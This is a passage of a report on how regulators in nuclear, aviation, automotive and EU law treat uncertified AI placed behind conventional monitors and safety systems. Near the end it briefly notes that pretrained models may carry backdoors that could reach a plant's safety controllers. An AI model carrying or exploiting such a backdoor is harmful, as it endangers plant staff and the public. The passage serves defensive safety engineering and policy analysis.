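Adelard, the consultancy that studied AI safety for ONR, describes three claims that could justify using an AI in a nuclear plant. These claims are Adelard's advice, not ONR policy.

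- **The plant can tolerate the AI's failures.** Nothing the AI puts out can lead to a hazard, and the plant carries on normally without anyone judging whether the output was right.
- **Other components prevent the harm.** The AI could cause a hazard, but automatic equipment or a person stops it.
- **The AI removes greater risks.** The AI could cause a hazard, but it prevents or reduces more serious ones.

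An owner may need a different claim for each hazard. On the solvent tank, the plant could tolerate a badly timed valve adjustment, and the shutdown loop would prevent an overflow.

In Britain, a tolerable risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so none of these claims is enough, not even the claim that every output has safe limits. Suppose the tank would overflow once in 10,000 years with either the AI or the old controller. The risk with the AI is then tolerable, but the AI can also fail in unfamiliar ways, and the owner has not yet given a reason for preferring it.

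Adelard thinks the same test may make it hard to justify an AI where a conventional system could do the job adequately and reliably. But having a conventional system available to take over also counts in the AI's favour. The owner therefore needs a backup that can keep the plant safe but does the everyday job clearly worse than the AI. The tank's old controller is a good example, since it prevents an overflow but lets the level swing between 190 and 210 cm.

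Adelard considers optimisation the most suitable work for AI, because engineers can often confine it to a range of settings they know are safe. For instance, an AI that keeps temperatures steadier puts less stress on the equipment, but the benefit could be cancelled if the AI also caused more unnecessary shutdowns. A small improvement on some inputs is unlikely to be enough if the AI adds significant new hazards.

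The claim that the AI removes greater risks is the furthest from giving it no credit, because the benefit depends on the AI performing well. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. An AI doing this work might damage the cabinet, but that risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers would avoid. Adelard adds that the comparison must include recovery from failures. If a robot keeps breaking down in a radioactive room and people have to fetch it, they may receive a higher dose than they would have from the original job.

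### How far British nuclear regulation has got

*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the consultancy Adelard, proposes that the nuclear industry start with the least critical uses. It describes four groups but advises against treating them as fixed levels.

| Group | Why the AI might be acceptable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The AI performs no safety function and cannot interfere with one | Predicting when parts need maintenance |
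| Some safety risk, easy to contain | Conventional limits and monitors catch most failures | Limited control of a process, or an AI that can trip the plant with a conventional backup |
| Some safety risk, hard to contain | The consequences are mild enough, for instance because a safe state exists | An autonomous AI whose decisions a simpler rule-based model checks |
| Critical to safety | The AI removes greater risks and developers restrict its design and use | An AI that acts only under effective human supervision |

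Adelard wants evidence about the AI itself even in the group with minimal risk. The owner needs a convincing argument that the AI won't interfere with the safety system, including grounds for confidence that it works well enough not to put undue stress on that system. The owner could use a record of good performance, which gives the AI some credit, or avoid giving it credit by installing a device that caps the demands on the safety system.

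The route map's risk ratings depend on the AI's autonomy, the effect of a failure on safety functions, and whether a conventional monitor or a person would notice the failure. The route map rates an AI with limited control as medium risk and a fully autonomous one as high risk. The ratings leave out how often an AI fails, because Adelard thinks this may be hard to determine.

The consultancy Adelard places the industry early in the first of three phases, during which the industry identifies the gaps. In the second, which Adelard expects to take one to five years, regulators would accept the first AI components for undemanding uses. AI in control rooms belongs to the third phase, which it puts at three to ten years. Adelard also judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment.

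*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined two proposed uses of AI to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either would conflict with existing British regulation, which sets goals and lets the owner choose the technology. ONR also reports indications that a suitable architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. These findings are not a formal regulatory position, and neither AI controlled a plant.

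Participants in RegLab, an international project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, reached similar conclusions about a hypothetical AI that only monitors a reactor's live data for anomalies. Regulators and technical organisations from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States supported the project. According to the agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that explainability is not enough where the safety implications are serious, and that layers of defence remain essential.

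Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that the participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers when they discussed using the AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. They suggested corroborating the AI's output with fixed rules or physical models. Their concern is reasonable because even an AI that only gives information can reduce a safety margin if the owner relies on it to move the limits.

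### Aviation

ASTM F3269, the drone standard, is unusually explicit that the complex function needs no assurance if the components that guard it have enough. But it is only an industry standard, so a developer who follows it still has to convince the US Federal Aviation Administration that the monitor and the recovery function are adequate for the particular aircraft and its job. This may be fairly easy for a cargo drone that can end its flight over empty land.

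Large aircraft are more difficult. ARP4754A, the industry's established guideline for aircraft systems, grades the rigour of development from Level A, the strictest, to Level E. If independent parts share the job of preventing a failure that could destroy the aircraft, one can be developed to Level A and the others to a lower level, but not below Level C. An uncertified neural network has no level. Under this guideline, a conventional monitor and backup would reduce, but not eliminate, what the developer had to show for the network.

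The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on the learned component itself, through learning assurance, which is evidence about the component's data and training. A network could need this evidence to play even a minor part in a large aircraft. F3269 allows a developer to omit it, so the same autopilot might need no evidence of its own on a small drone but a great deal on an airliner.

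### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is QM ("quality management"), for which normal good development practice is enough. The standard lets developers split a requirement between two elements. An ASIL D requirement, for example, can become two B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM. The last of these splits is the closest to using an uncertified AI behind conventional protection.

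A split is valid only if each element could meet the original safety requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Developers have to check whether a single cause could make both elements fail and whether a failure of one could spread to the other. Any part the elements share has to meet the original grade, so a guard and an AI that use the same lidar would need an ASIL D lidar. The guard in Synergistic Simplex gets lane positions from the AI, so it would probably fail the independence condition unless the lane detection also met the full requirement.

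Requiring each element to be sufficient on its own rules out the tasks for which cars most need AI. A conventional braking system that detects large stationary obstacles can meet the requirement not to hit them, but no conventional element can recognise every pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb. That requirement therefore cannot be split between the AI and a conventional element.

Perception can also cause harm without a fault in the usual sense, when a working network misreads an unusual scene. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits, and a newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the AI itself. Its published contents list (ISO, 2024) includes applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and linking that work to the safety of the whole vehicle. With an emphasis on machine learning, ISO describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk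 remains. ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore most useful for AI that the safety claim partly depends on.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a *safety component* of certain regulated products. The 2024 Act defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Under the second test, almost any controller of a dangerous machine might have qualified, even if separate equipment protected against its failure.

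The EU has since narrowed the definition in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the new definition covers an AI system only if it is likely to harm people or property. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that AI functions which only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically count as high-risk, provided their failure creates no risk to health or safety.

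An AI that saves fuel in a boiler optimises performance, so its status depends on that proviso. A failure of the AI could burst the boiler if the assessor considers the AI alone, but if the assessor includes the relief valve, the valve normally opens and nobody is hurt. The owner has a good argument for including the valve if it can handle every demand the AI could cause. The argument is weak if the safety case assumes one demand a year and only the AI's correct operation keeps demands that rare, because a failure of the AI would then create a real risk.

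The EU's Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, that a supplier sells separately, and that the machine does not need in order to work. An AI that runs the machine's normal operation would rarely fit this definition. The Omnibus exempts machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Instead, the European Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the Commission's deadline to clarify the rules, so manufacturers may have to design machines before they know the details.

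Aircraft and cars were already outside most of the AI Act's direct requirements, because the EU regulates them through their own safety laws. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* notes that the Omnibus also amended the regulation that governs EASA.

The duties for high-risk AI will apply later than the EU first planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives two dates:

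- **2 December 2027** for a list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives the later date for the narrower definition too. Operators of electricity or heating networks might therefore have to work with the broader definition for eight months. But they could also argue that an AI that controls the heating supply in normal operation is not a safety component. The AI Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it but are not necessary for it to function, such as a water pressure monitor.

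Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An owner who retrains an AI could therefore bring an existing system under the Act. A new version that does the same job within the same limits looks like a minor change, but one that controls more valves probably does not.

### How the sectors compare

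| Field | How far an uncertified AI may go | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants | It can run the process, though TR 5469 is stricter about opaque networks | The protection is independent and can handle the demands |
| Nuclear plants | Regulators accept the principle but have set no general rule | Several independent layers, and in Britain a reason to prefer AI |
| Drones under ASTM F3269 | It can fly the drone | An assured monitor and recovery function that the authority accepts |
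| Large aircraft | It cannot share in preventing a catastrophic failure without assurance of its own | At least Level C for each independent part |
| Road vehicles | It can do jobs for which another element meets the full safety requirement | Independence of the two elements |
| Products under the EU AI Act | It can avoid the high-risk duties | Its failure creates no risk to health or safety |

The differences largely follow from how easily each system can reach a safe state. A process plant can usually shut down and a drone can come down on empty land, but an airliner has to keep flying with whatever equipment still works. Nuclear plants can shut down too, but an accident could be so severe that regulators want more than one layer of protection behind the AI.

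### Duties that remain when the AI carries no safety claim

An owner who claims no safety credit for the AI still has to control changes to it. Engineers can often show that a correction to conventional software has introduced no faults elsewhere, but Adelard warns that after a change to a learned model, the owner may have to repeat the hazard analysis as well as the tests. ONR is more flexible, saying that not every change needs complete revalidation as long as the owner has a proportionate way of assessing its impact.

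The two positions are compatible if the safety case states its assumptions clearly. After retraining the solvent tank's AI, the owner needs to check that the new version has the same connections as the old one, that the limits on its output still apply, and that the device that caps its demands still works. If the safety case assumed a measured demand rate, the owner would also need to measure it again. Nobody needs to prove again that the AI chooses good valve openings.

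Owners still have a duty to secure the AI, because an attacker might use it to get into the plant. ONR wants them to check continually where data, models and software come from. Adelard points out that most commercial developers start from a model that somebody else trained, which may contain a backdoor. If the safety case already covers the AI's worst behaviour, a backdoor that only moves the inlet valve adds no further hazard, but one that reaches the safety controllers' network could do what the Triton attackers tried to do. The first priority is therefore to secure the boundary between the AI and the protection equipment.

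The protective equipment may not stay conventional. Adelard expects that bought-in products will increasingly contain code written by language models. TR 5469 counts helping to develop a safety system as a separate use of AI, at Level B1 or B2. An owner should therefore ask whoever supplies a shutdown controller how they wrote its software. If one language model helped to write both the monitor and the shutdown logic, the two may contain the same mistake.

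The owner remains responsible even when a contractor supplies the AI. ONR expects owners to know enough to judge what they are buying, and notes that suppliers may be reluctant to share evidence because of intellectual property concerns. Before the AI is installed, a contract should therefore guarantee the owner access to performance data and notice of every update. Owners also have to consider how using the AI will affect their staff's skills over the years, particularly if staff would have to take over when it is unavailable.

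Owners can prepare most easily for the duty to show evidence of benefit. ONR wants them to compare the AI with the alternatives over the life of the system but acknowledges that there is often little real-world data. A trial like the one on the two building cooling systems, in which the AI and the conventional controller ran on alternate days, would supply such data. Owners could record trips, alarms and manual interventions as well as the energy saved.

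ONR also suggests that owners start with strict controls and relax some if experience shows they are unnecessarily burdensome. This makes sense for controls that compensate for doubts about the AI's performance, such as having a person check every item it sorts. Applying the same approach to the shutdown system would repeat the mistake AECL made with the Therac-25.
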